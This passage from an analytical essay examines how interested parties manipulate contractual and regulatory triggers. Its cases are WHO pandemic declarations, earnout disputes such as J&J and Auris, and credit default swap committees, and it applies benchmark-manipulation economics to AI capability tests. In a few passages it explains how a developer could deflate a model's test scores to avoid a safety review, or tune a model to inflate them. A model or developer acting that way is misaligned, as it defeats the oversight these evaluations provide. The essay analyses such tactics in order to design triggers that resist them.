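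The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took up the matter the same month. Its report, by the British politician Paul Flynn, criticised the lack of transparency, the waste of public money and the unjustified fear. Critics also pointed out that, weeks before the phase 6 declaration, WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The removal made it look as if WHO had lowered the threshold to activate the contracts.

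In 2011, an independent review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. The formal definition of phase 6 had been based on spread, not severity, so the change to the website had not altered the threshold. The committee also noted that governments had to order vaccine while the severity of the virus was still very uncertain.

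But the review criticised WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently and for failing to disclose its advisers' interests promptly. WHO had withheld the committee members' names to protect them from outside pressure. Fineberg's committee thought this secrecy could work for a one-day meeting but was unsuitable for a group that served for more than a year. The secrecy had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide.

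The review is persuasive about the declaration, because the virus plainly met the definition of phase 6. Its finding on influence is weaker, because a review can miss improper pressure. The declaration also did not cause all the spending. Britain had ordered some vaccine in May, before phase 6, and governments chose for themselves how many doses to buy.

The contracts had a simpler fault, which would have remained even if the advisers had no industry ties. The buyers used Phase 6 as their trigger, though WHO had designed it for another purpose. Phase 6 measured how far a virus had spread, but a government's need for vaccine also depends on how many people the virus will kill. WHO's finding was correct, but for a buyer who wanted protection against a severe pandemic, it was closer to a false trigger. Even that judgement is uncertain, because laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths but researchers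 later estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the first year.

An AI contract could repeat the mistake if, for example, the engineering licence ended whenever a regulator classified the developer's model as a systemic risk. If the regulator did so because the model can help with cyberattacks, the industrial firm would lose its cheap access even though the model still couldn't design a bridge. The regulator would also know that its finding would decide a commercial dispute.

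### New money and duties

A WHO declaration is a convenient trigger for others to use because it is public and dated. Some travel insurance policies exclude losses from an outbreak once WHO has declared a pandemic. A policy could also pay out when WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). In 2026, such a policy would have been triggered on May 17. To set its price, however, the seller would have had to predict the personal judgement of one official, whose predecessors and committees had waited months to act in similar outbreaks.

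Donors have also created funds that can provide money soon after a declaration. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched its First Response Fund in 2024 to pay for vaccines at the start of an emergency. It first used the fund that September, five weeks after the mpox declaration, when it agreed to buy up to 500,000 doses. A false trigger is less of a problem for this kind of fund than for an insurer, because the fund's managers can still decide how much to spend.

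The most ambitious plan is in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Under its unfinished annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, companies that used them would sign contracts with WHO and provide some of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests.

A draft from March 2026, the IGWG Bureau's *WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2026), ties the companies' main duties to WHO's two tiers.

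| WHO's finding | What a manufacturer under contract would owe |
|---|---|
| Neither | Annual payments, plus at least two forms of help such as training or licences |
| PHEIC | Further supply commitments, such as priority access for WHO at affordable prices |
| Pandemic emergency | A target of 20 percent of production as it is made, with at least 10 percent donated and the rest reserved at affordable prices |

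A hypothetical company makes 100 million doses of a vaccine that it could sell for $10 each, and the "affordable" price is $4. In a PHEIC, WHO asks for 10 million doses at that price, which costs the company $60 million in lost revenue. In a pandemic emergency, the company donates 10 million doses and sells WHO another 10 million at $4, for a total loss of $160 million. The Director-General's choice between the two tiers is worth $100 million to this company, and there may be several such companies.

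The draft partly reverses the incentive manufacturers had in 2009. Those with sleeping contracts gained when WHO declared phase 6, but under the annex they would have to give up part of their output. They might still welcome a declaration if it brought enough new orders. Countries that cannot make vaccines would have a clear interest in the higher tier, and they have votes in WHO.

WHO would also have a stake. Under the draft, it would sign the contracts, receive the doses and assess who needs them, and its Director-General would decide when the largest duties applied. WHO would presumably pass the doses on, so nobody there would profit personally. But the organisation could do its job better with more vaccine, and an official who wants to save lives might stretch the definition to get it. Disclosing financial interests would not reveal this bias.

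The Director-General would also face pressure over when to end an emergency. The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years, and one committee recommended prolonging it partly to "maintain global attention". If a company owed a fifth of its output for as long as a pandemic emergency continued, every additional month would cost it money.

### Ways around the proposed trigger

Covington (2026), a law firm that advises drug companies, warns its clients that either declaration would activate duties for them. It also explains that the annex would bind only companies that sign a contract with WHO, so a company that can get a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere might avoid those duties by not signing. Many poorer countries want a rule of "no contract, no access" to prevent this.

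A list of covered diseases could leave another gap. According to Covington, a draft list that circulated around January 2026 included the Zaire and Sudan species of Ebola but not Bundibugyo, the species that caused the emergency four months later. Negotiators have not agreed on a list, and the alternative is a general definition. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes the version under discussion in September, which covers pathogens that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. This definition could cover new diseases, but somebody would have to judge whether each pathogen met it, and a company could dispute whether a virus like Bundibugyo qualifies even after WHO had declared a PHEIC over it.

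The negotiators are mainly arguing about access and contracts. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival models from July. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where pathogens and data should be kept and when companies' duties should begin. The Africa Group's model would leave samples and data with the countries or regions that provide them, while the EU has proposed a hybrid. Countries also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer. Minimum terms would give companies another chance to weaken the consequence of a declaration without influencing the declaration itself.

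The ninth round of talks opened on November 2, 2026. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Tedros urged countries to settle for a system that works and improve it later. The talks ended on November 13 without a finished text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is complete, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it, so a WHO emergency declaration does not yet create any obligations for companies under the annex.

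### Whether flexible judgement can survive the money

The 2026 Ebola declaration is a strong argument for leaving the decision to a person. Tedros recognised a large outbreak from eight confirmed cases, earlier than any trigger based on confirmed deaths could have operated. But this flexibility does not guarantee a fast decision, since the same procedure took almost a year to produce a declaration in the outbreak that began in 2018.

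Interests other than money could also corrupt such decisions. In 2014, WHO officials were weighing trade and diplomacy even though a declaration activated no large contracts. Attaching money to a declaration could even help, because an affected government that expects vaccines and funds has less reason to resist one. This is the best argument for the draft annex, and it applies most clearly to poor countries that would otherwise face travel restrictions and receive little in return.

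The danger is greater at the higher tier. A Director-General who knows that a declaration will redirect a fifth of the world's vaccine production may hesitate to make it in a borderline case, or may make it because the vaccine is needed. Either choice could be defensible as health policy, but it would change what the finding means. A company could reasonably complain that WHO had considered the need for vaccine before deciding whether the definition was met.

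Since COVID-19, committee statements have regularly covered ethics rules and conflicts of interest, so Müller and Behrendt's claim that the amended Regulations contain no safeguards against pressure from drug companies is too strong as a description of current practice. But the ethics rules apply to the advisers, and the draft annex would put more pressure on the Director-General, whose finding activates the duties. The Director-General can also overrule the advisers or act before they meet.

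Publishing the reasons for decisions on both tiers, including decisions not to use the higher one, would be an easy improvement. It would not stop a determined Director-General, but companies and governments could compare one decision with the next, as Hemmat and Amri did with the committees. The annex could also spread the duties over more steps, so that less depends on a single finding. If a company owed 5 percent of its output in a PHEIC, and more as the disease reached more countries, it would have less reason to dispute whether the outbreak was a "pandemic emergency" but more reason to dispute the case counts.

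## What happens when a party with a stake controls the milestone or sits on the committee?

When a buyer and a seller disagree about what a company is worth, they can make part of the price, called an earnout, depend on what the company achieves after the sale. The buyer then runs the business, so it controls the work that could oblige it to pay. Credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, have a related problem because firms that trade the swaps also rule on whether a default has happened. Lawsuits over earnouts have made internal emails public, so they offer better evidence of how an interested party behaves than outsiders have about any AI developer.

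### The surgical robot that never reached its milestones

In April 2019 the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones, eight of which depended on clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table follows the list in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on the dispute.

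| Milestone | Deadline (end of year) | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform, a six-armed operating robot, cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | 2021 | $400 million |
| iPlatform cleared for four broader groups of procedures | 2023 | $150 million each |
| Either robot cleared for a procedure inside the digestive tract | 2023 | $150 million |
| Monarch, a robot that guides a flexible scope, cleared for urology | 2020 | $100 million |
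| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased soft tissue | 2022 | $100 million |
| Total robot sales of $575 million | 2022 | $500 million |
| Total robot sales of $1.65 billion | 2024 | $500 million |

J&J was already developing a rival robot, Verb, which was behind schedule. Auris worried that its new owner would favour Verb, so it negotiated a contract that required J&J to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the eight regulatory milestones. The contract defined these efforts as those J&J usually gave its own "priority" devices of similar potential at a similar stage. It also barred J&J from basing business decisions on the cost of the earnout.

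Within days of the sale, J&J planned a contest, called Project Manhattan, between Auris's iPlatform and Verb's robot. Auris diverted more than 80 people to prepare a prototype only months old for seven demanding operations. iPlatform won, and J&J then merged it with Verb's robot. More than 200 Verb employees joined the iPlatform team, and within a year every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left.

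J&J had predicted in its own documents that the merger would cause a year's delay. When its chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, a colleague answered that the value improved after accounting for what would happen to the contingent payment. Gorsky approved the plan. In April 2020 J&J wrote the milestones down to zero, which added $983.6 million to its profit for the quarter, and it later replaced staff bonuses tied to the contract's milestones. It shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021 and never paid any of the earnout.

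### What the courts awarded

Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued in October 2020. J&J argued that the contract let it manage the robots as part of its wider business, and that iPlatform had technical faults. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge, Will (2024), found that the faults were expected and solvable, and that J&J had come up with this defence after Fortis sued. The judge also found that Project Manhattan alone breached the contract.

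Will could not know whether iPlatform would have won clearance under a more helpful owner. The judge therefore multiplied each missed payment by the chance of success that the two companies had estimated at the time of the sale, which was 75 percent for the first milestone and 80 percent for the other five that depended on iPlatform. In millions of dollars, the contract damages were

0.75 × 400 + 0.80 × (5 × 150) = 300 + 600 = 900.

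Will awarded another $60.9 million for fraud over the soft tissue milestone. In a January 2019 call, Gorsky had told Auris's founder that the $100 million milestone payment was so certain that J&J regarded it as money up front. The milestone relied on a J&J device, and a patient had died the month before in a study of that device. J&J's deal team knew about the death and the resulting FDA inspection ten days before the call, but Auris learned of them only after the sale. An AI developer could mislead an investor in the same way by negotiating a milestone while withholding its latest test results.

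With interest, the award came to just over $1 billion. On January 12, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of it but removed the $300 million for the first milestone. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, puts the final judgment at about $811 million and calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

### What an efforts clause can and cannot do

Negotiators treat promises of "best", "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable" efforts as different levels of commitment. According to Will, Delaware courts have treated them as largely interchangeable, so the contract's definition matters more than the label. The definition can be outward-facing, comparing the buyer with other companies in its industry, or inward-facing, comparing it with its own past practice. Inward-facing definitions usually favour the buyer, but the one in the Auris contract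 helped the seller because J&J had clearly treated another of its surgical robots, Velys, as a priority. The Velys team had started with a simple version and received cash bonuses for fast clearance, and its robot had not had to compete with another for survival.

The contract also listed ten factors J&J could consider, including profitability and competition. J&J argued that these factors preserved its freedom to make ordinary business decisions. LeGrow replied that they let J&J adjust its efforts within the range it gave priority devices, and that J&J's reading would have left the word "priority" with no purpose. A court can therefore enforce an efforts clause against a powerful buyer if the clause names a standard and a real product serves as an example of it.

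A similar clause might help with AI tests. It could require a developer to put as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities as it puts into the benchmark scores in its launch announcements. The effort behind those scores would then be the standard for comparison, as Velys was for J&J.

Such a clause has limits. The Auris shareholders lost their contract claims over Monarch because J&J had given priority to some parts of that programme, even though it had cut back others. They also lost most of their fraud claims, because promises of access to J&J's "global candy store" of resources were too vague. Their success over iPlatform depended on emails that J&J had written and kept. Gorsky's phone had automatically deleted some text messages after J&J's lawyers told him to preserve evidence. The trial judge considered this negligent but not deliberate. The two sides produced more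 than 1.5 million documents, and the case took over five years. Shareholders can still be compensated after such a delay, but a safety review would come too late to be useful.

The damages were also a weak deterrent. J&J had to pay roughly the expected value of the missed milestones at signing, plus interest, so a buyer with some chance of escaping a lawsuit could still expect to save money by neglecting the product.

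### A milestone that became impossible

The first milestone could not be met as written. It required clearance through 510(k), a route in which the FDA compares a new device with one already on the market. In 2019 the FDA closed that route to new surgical robots and directed them to another, De Novo. J&J's staff expected the change to delay iPlatform by only about 60 days, and Auris had allowed five months for surprises. Will therefore ruled that J&J should have pursued De Novo clearance and treated it as equivalent to 510(k) clearance.

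The Supreme Court disagreed. Every Delaware contract contains an implied duty of good faith, which courts can use to fill a gap when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated. But the De Novo route already existed when the companies signed, and the FDA had warned Auris months earlier that 510(k) might not suit iPlatform, so the companies could have written "510(k) or any alternative pathway". The result is odd, because J&J still had to seek De Novo clearance to make the later milestones achievable, yet would have owed nothing for the first one even if it had succeeded.

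*Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) presents the ruling as an example of how little the implied duty can do. Two older cases that LeGrow cites are equally strict. In one, a company had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", and the court refused to extend the promise to a newer kind of mobile licence. In the other, the drug company Glaxo owed royalties for as long as certain patents remained valid. Glaxo voluntarily gave up a key patent, stopped paying and won, because the contract's definition of a valid patent excluded any that Glaxo had disclaimed.

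A contract that names one AI benchmark runs the same risk. If a payment depended on one of the coding tests that OpenAI stopped recommending, and the test's publisher withdrew it, a judge following the Auris ruling would be unlikely to substitute a better test, because anyone drafting an AI contract today can foresee that benchmarks eventually stop being useful.

### Celgene's rights and the missed deadline

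In 2019 the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene for $80.3 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). For each Celgene share, it gave one of its own shares, $50 in cash and a contingent value right, a tradable promise of another $9. The $9 was due only if the FDA approved three Celgene drugs by set deadlines. These promised payments totaled more than $6 billion, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (Second Circuit, 2026).

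Bristol met the first deadline. The FDA approved the second drug, the cancer treatment Breyanzi, on February 5, 2021, 36 days after its deadline of December 31, 2020. The third drug was approved that March, within its deadline. All three drugs reached patients, but the rights had already expired and their holders received nothing. If each approval had been worth $3 per right, the delay would have cost the holders a third of the money, and Bristol would have had a third as much to gain from it.

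The holders allege that Bristol broke its promise to use "Diligent Efforts" to win approval in time. Investors who had bought the rights allege in a separate complaint, *In re Bristol-Myers Squibb Company CVR Securities Litigation* (2022), that the manufacturing section of the Breyanzi application was deficient. Bristol said in November 2020 that pandemic travel restrictions had prevented the FDA from inspecting a contractor's factory in Texas. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that loses months correcting its paperwork is more exposed to a delayed inspection. The late approval does not prove that Bristol broke its promise, because a diligent company could also have missed a deadline by five weeks during a pandemic.

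No court has yet decided whether Bristol was diligent. Much of the litigation has been about who may sue. Under the contract, a trustee acts for the holders. In December 2020 a large investor complained that the original trustee was affiliated with Bristol, and owners of a majority of the rights replaced it with UMB Bank. Bristol announced the change itself. But more than two years into UMB's lawsuit, Bristol argued that only registered holders could replace a trustee. The registered holder of nearly all the rights was a nominee company that held them for the real owners.

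A judge accepted this argument in September 2024 and dismissed the case. UMB sued again, and in December 2025 the same judge let the second suit proceed, including a claim that Bristol had acted in bad faith by removing the rights from the stock exchange, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reported. In August 2026 the Second Circuit revived the first suit as well, because Bristol had accepted UMB as trustee. The investors who had bought the rights sued for securities fraud and lost on appeal because they had not adequately alleged intent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025). UMB's main claim is easier to prove, because a company can fall short of diligence without intending to deceive anyone.

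### Traders who rule on defaults

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Many firms hold swaps on the same borrower, so they need a single ruling on whether it has defaulted. In 2009 the industry created Determinations Committees to make that ruling. *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024), an article by the industry's trade association, ISDA, explains that swaps could not have moved to clearing houses without the committees, because a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and needs the same result on both sides. The committees' decisions are binding, unlike the advice of WHO's emergency committees.

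*Taking a Look at the DCs* (O'Malia, 2024) confirms that the committee members are firms that trade in the market. For most of the committees' history, a full committee had 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling that a default had occurred needed 80 percent of the votes, or 12 out of 15. The ten banks therefore needed at least two investment firms to vote with them, and any four members could block a decision. If the vote fell short, the question went to a panel of three outside reviewers.

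Members could vote even when their firms held swaps that depended on the result. The system relied on the high majority required and on the mix of interests, since some members would gain from a default and others would lose. That is a reasonable safeguard when interests are mixed, but it would work badly for a panel of AI developers deciding whether models had reached a dangerous capability, because they might all prefer the same answer.

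Greece's debt restructuring in 2012 tested the committees' credibility. European officials wanted lenders to accept losses voluntarily, partly so that the swaps would not pay out. By the end of February, Greece had given itself the legal power to force losses on unwilling lenders, and the European Central Bank had exchanged its Greek bonds for new ones exempt from those losses. On March 1 the committee ruled unanimously that no default event had occurred. Swap buyers complained that their protection was worthless. Greece then used its new power, and on March 9 the committee ruled unanimously that the swaps should pay.

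The March 1 ruling was defensible because Greece had not yet forced losses on anyone, and the reversal eight days later makes bias a less likely explanation. But outsiders could not see which members held which swaps, so they could not rule out bias.

### Reforms since 2023

At the end of 2023 ISDA commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the committees. Linklaters recommended independent members, a separate body to govern the rules, and letting a simple majority refer complex questions to an independent panel, which would make it much easier to get a second opinion. ISDA (2024) reported that a consultation found broad support for many of the recommendations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) describes reducing conflicts of interest as one of the main aims.

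The separate body came first, in July 2025, when ISDA published a charter for a Governance Committee that can change the rules but takes no part in rulings, according to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*. This keeps anyone from rewriting a rule to win a pending case, provided the two groups stay separate. The industry still has influence over the rules, though. IFR's *ISDA proposes independent committee for CDS panels* (2025) reported that the new body would have 15 to 20 senior professionals from banks, investors and other firms with experience in the swap market.

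Later changes have been more administrative. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026) have proposed new rules on how members learn of a question. In June 2026 ISDA and the Governance Committee chose S&P Global Market Intelligence as secretary and to run the committees' systems, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026). An outside secretary may keep better records, but the members still cast the votes.

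### A default made to order

A fairer committee would not have solved the 2018 problem with Hovnanian, an American housebuilder. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps that would pay if Hovnanian defaulted. It offered Hovnanian new loans on generous terms if the company skipped an interest payment it could easily afford. Hovnanian's own subsidiary held the bonds, so the missed payment would hurt almost nobody except the firms that had sold the swaps.

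The deal was also designed to raise the payout. After a default, a swap pays the difference between a bond's face value and its market price. If the cheapest eligible bond trades at 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes 60 cents. Hovnanian agreed to issue long-dated bonds with a low interest rate, which would trade far below face value even if the company was healthy.

Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued, and a judge declined to block the deal in advance. The American derivatives regulator warned in April 2018 that manufactured defaults could amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment in May, but GSO and Solus settled before the grace period ended. Hovnanian then paid the interest, so the swaps were never triggered and the committee did not have to decide whether an arranged default counted. The committee would have found it hard to rule that it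 didn't under the wording of the time, because a borrower that misses a payment and lets the grace period expire has defaulted.

GlobalCapital's *ISDA makes move on CDS reform, targeting manufactured defaults* reported that ISDA was planning safeguards. Under the change ISDA published in 2019, a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the borrower's finances. This ties the indicator (a missed payment) to the condition swap buyers care about (a borrower in trouble).

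The drawback is that a fairly mechanical test now requires judgement about why a company did not pay, and an honest buyer of protection may have to argue the point. The change also doesn't prevent the opposite tactic, in which a firm that has sold swaps lends a struggling borrower just enough to survive until the swaps expire.

### Measurement, decider and event

In these disputes, an interested party can influence the outcome in three ways. It can change the measurement, so that the same facts produce a different number. It can influence the decider, so that the same number leads to a different ruling. Or it can change the event itself, so that an honest decider with accurate data still reaches the result the party wants. The table shows what each might look like for an AI capability.

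| Target | Case or opportunity in finance | Developer that wants the finding | Developer that fears the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Hovnanian's low-priced bonds, which would have enlarged the payout | Submits a version tuned for the test | Gives the model too small a computing budget |
| Decider | Committee members voting on swaps that their firms hold | Nominates panel members who own its shares | Picks a lenient reviewer |
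| Event | Hovnanian's skipped payment, J&J's neglect of iPlatform | Pays a friendly client to accept an easy project as an engineer's work | Stops a training run just below the compute threshold |

Audits and independent appointments can help protect the measurement and the decision-maker from manipulation, but they do little against a party that controls whether the event happens. iPlatform did miss its milestones, so even an impartial panel would have found that it had. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 would likewise have judged only the systems that OpenAI chose to build and declare.

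A rule is sometimes meant to encourage a party to control the event. If a developer abandons a dangerous model to avoid a safety review, the danger is gone too. But if it stops training just short of a compute threshold and reaches the same capability with a method that uses less compute, it has changed the indicator but not the underlying condition. Hovnanian's default also changed only the indicator, since the company missed a payment without being in distress.

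A party to a commercial contract can do harm even when it changes whether the condition is actually met. Suppose a technology company buys an AI laboratory and agrees to pay its founders $1 billion if their model passes the professional engineering examination by the end of 2028. The buyer could move the best researchers to another product, as J&J effectively did, or send the examiners an incomplete application that November. The model would then really have failed to qualify. The founders would need to show how the buyer had treated its own priority models, which might be easier than it was for Auris's shareholders, because a laboratory records how many hours of computing time each project receives.

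## When is manipulating a trigger worth the cost?

GSO's offer to Hovnanian made sense only if the swaps would pay GSO more than the cheap loans cost it. Anyone considering tampering with a capability trigger faces the same comparison. The trigger's designer can reduce the value of a false result or make one harder to produce.

### The gap a party will pay to close

Suppose a party gains S if a trigger operates, and moving the indicator costs it c per point. If the honest score is g points below the threshold, manipulation pays whenever

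c × g < S, or g < S/c.

Suppose the engineering licence ends when a model scores 70 on the examination. If the developer gains $500 million when the licence ends and each extra point costs $20 million, it will pay to close any gap of less than 25 points, so it would manipulate any honest score between 45 and 70. With an honest score of 69, it could spend $20 million to gain $500 million.

A graduated payout removes that jump. If the price the firm pays rises evenly as the score goes from 50 to 90, the developer's $500 million is spread over 40 points. Each point is then worth $12.5 million but still costs $20 million, so the developer loses money on every point it adds, whatever its honest score. The range has to be wider than 25 points, because over a shorter one each point would be worth more than it costs. A jump at the start brings back part of the problem. If 30 percent of the money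 arrives at the first threshold, as in Jamaica's bond, $150 million depends on a single point, and the developer will pay to close a gap of up to 7.5 points.

Graduated payouts have drawbacks. The firm would pay more for a model that can do only part of an engineer's job. Both sides would also have a reason to argue over every point, whereas under the all-or-nothing licence a three-point dispute matters only when the score is near 70. Some consequences, such as whether a developer may release a model, are also hard to divide.

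### Cheap points, penalties and scores pushed down

The calculation assumes that every point costs the same, that the developer knows its honest score, and that nobody catches or opposes it. The first assumption is the least realistic. Suppose better prompts and tools can add five points for $2 million each, while every further point still costs $20 million. Under the all-or-nothing licence, the developer will now close a gap of up to 29.5 points. Under the graduated one, it will buy only the five cheaper points, for a profit of $52.5 million.

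The graduated payout thus makes large manipulation unprofitable but small manipulation routine, since inflating a score by five points is profitable almost anywhere in the range. Routine inflation is easier for the firm to handle, because it can expect any developer to add those points and allow for them when it negotiates the price. It can't do that for a 29-point jump that may or may not happen.

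Penalties add a fixed cost to cheating, regardless of the size of the gap. If the developer has a 20 percent chance of losing $1 billion for cheating, its expected penalty is $200 million, and the largest gap worth closing falls from 25 points to 15. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for violating a published safety framework, would reduce the largest gap worth closing by 0.05 points even if the developer were certain to pay.

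The model gives a worse result for the safety law, because a developer can lower a score more cheaply than it can raise one. Suppose that avoiding a review is worth $500 million and lowering the score costs $1 million a point. The developer could then afford a reduction of 500 points, five times the length of a 100-point scale. Spreading the consequences evenly over the whole scale would still make each point worth $5 million, five times what it costs to lower the score by a point. Graduated consequences cannot solve this problem unless c, the cost per point, also rises, which in practice means that someone other than the developer has to run the tests.

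### Benchmarks made from interested parties' trades

Economists have studied a similar problem in financial benchmarks, which are published prices or interest rates that determine payments under other contracts. Zhang (2019) examines manipulation in markets where trades in an asset set the benchmark for contracts on it. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* describes how a trader can offer shares at a low price to pull the benchmark down. The trader loses money on the sales but profits overall if its other holdings gain enough from the lower benchmark.

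The gains from manipulation can be many times the cost. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) describes a trader on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency lending platform, who spent $10 million pushing up the recorded price of a token. The trader borrowed against the overvalued tokens, withdrew more than $116 million and defaulted. Manipulators can also push a price down until it crosses the threshold at which a lending contract automatically sells a borrower's collateral. This trigger is all-or-nothing, and the sale goes ahead without anyone having to rule on whether the price was genuine.

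*Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) analyses the problem from the point of view of the administrator who calculates the benchmark. The administrator wants to estimate an asset's fair value but has to rely on the transactions of traders whose profits depend on the estimate. These traders can misreport or trade at distorted prices. The model considers linear formulas, in which the benchmark is a weighted average of the reported prices and the administrator chooses the weights.

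Their main result concerns traders who split their orders. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) show that if the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, the best linear unbiased formula is the volume-weighted average price. If trade i has size sᵢ and price pᵢ, this average is

(s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_Np_N) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N).

The published version adds that only one linear formula withstands a certain form of collusion among traders, and presents the analysis as a basis for volume weighting.

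An example shows why splitting matters. Ten honest traders each buy 10 units of an asset at its fair price of $100, and a manipulator buys at $110.

| The manipulator buys | Manipulator's loss | Benchmark if every trade counts equally | Benchmark weighted by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units in one trade | $100 | $100.91 | $100.91 |
| 10 units in ten trades | $100 | $105.00 | $100.91 |
| 100 units in one trade | $1,000 | $100.91 | $105.00 |

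With equal weights, splitting the order moves the benchmark more than five times as far, at no extra loss to the manipulator. Volume weighting removes that advantage, but a trader with enough money can dominate the average, as the last row shows.

Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion, that volume weighting encourages manipulation while equal weighting discourages it. The disagreement comes largely from the models' assumptions. Jarrow and Li model a large trader that can hide its trades behind the normal clearing of the market, while Duffie and Dworczak assume that manipulation costs rise in proportion to volume. An administrator has to know whether its traders find it easier to split orders or to place huge ones.

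### Mean, median or something in between

Hernando-Veciana asks which formula makes a given shift in the benchmark most expensive. The manipulator may face a variable cost, which rises with the distance each price is moved, and a fixed cost for each price moved, whatever the distance. The mean is best when fixed costs are negligible and each further step costs more than the last, while the median is best when variable costs are negligible. When both matter, the best formula is often a trimmed mean, which drops an equal share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

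The table applies this to nine invented engineering tests on which a model scores 50 without manipulation. The developer wants a combined score of 55. In the first row, moving a test's score by x points costs $100,000 × x². In the second row, corrupting a test costs $10 million and lets the developer choose its score.

| Type of cost | Mean | Median | Mean without the highest and lowest test |
|---|---|---|---|
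| Variable | $22.5 million (all nine tests up by 5) | $12.5 million (five up by 5) | $20 million (eight up by 5) |
| Fixed | $10 million (one up by 45) | $50 million (five up by 5) | $20 million (two up by 35) |

When each further point costs more than the last, no formula that returns the centre of a symmetric set of scores can cost more to move than the mean, and some cost less. This is because the least costly way to raise the mean by five is to raise every score by five, which also raises the median and the result of any other such formula by five. The proof for the median uses the same idea with a different attack.

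When fixed costs are large and the honest scores are identical, Hernando-Veciana also calculates how much to trim. Let k be the fixed cost, c(q) the variable cost of moving a score by q points, c′(q) the cost of the last of those points, and Δ the shift the manipulator needs. The share to drop from each end is

τ = ½ × (1 − c′(2Δ) / a(2Δ)), where a(q) = (k + c(q)) / q.

As fixed costs grow, the average cost per point, a, becomes much larger than the cost of the last point, so τ approaches one half and the formula approaches the median. If both costs in the table apply and the developer needs three points, τ is about 0.24, which means trimming roughly two of the nine tests from each end. Moving that trimmed mean costs $62.5 million, compared with about $54 million for the mean or the median. If the developer needs five points, τ is zero and the plain mean is best. The designer would therefore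 have to know the size of the gap in advance to choose τ.

This theory fits a pattern in finance. Traditional benchmarks are usually means, because moving them takes sustained trading. Cryptocurrency platforms tend to use medians. Traders there can borrow huge sums for an instant, so a large distortion costs them little more than a small one, but they have to pay to control the order of transactions each time they distort a price.

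Costs can also fall as a manipulator goes further. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, study automated exchanges that set a token's price from the ratio of two reserves. If the cash reserve is y, multiplying the price by r costs the manipulator

y × (√r + 1/√r − 2).

Each equal increase in price costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that. Suppose there are ten such exchanges with $1 million in cash each. Doubling their average price costs about $1.2 million if the manipulator moves all ten equally, and $1.6 million if it moves only one. Raising the average tenfold costs $14.8 million if it moves all ten, but only $7.6 million if it moves one. A mean that resists small distortions can therefore still be vulnerable to large ones. Similarly, a developer that has obtained the answers to a test needs almost no extra effort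 to raise its score beyond the first few points.

### From prices to test scores

The distinction between fixed and variable costs applies well to capability tests. Improving a model's prompts and tools for one test brings diminishing returns, which favours the mean, while the cost of stealing a test's answers is closer to fixed, which favours the median. Hernando-Veciana also finds that sources that are harder to manipulate should get more weight. If costs are purely fixed, each source's weight in the median should be proportional to the cost of manipulating it. For example, if corrupting a secret test costs $10 million and corrupting a public one costs $1 million, the secret test should get ten times the weight.

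Splitting also works on tests. If every test in a set counts equally, whoever writes the set can divide a favourable subject into ten short tests and give it ten times the influence.

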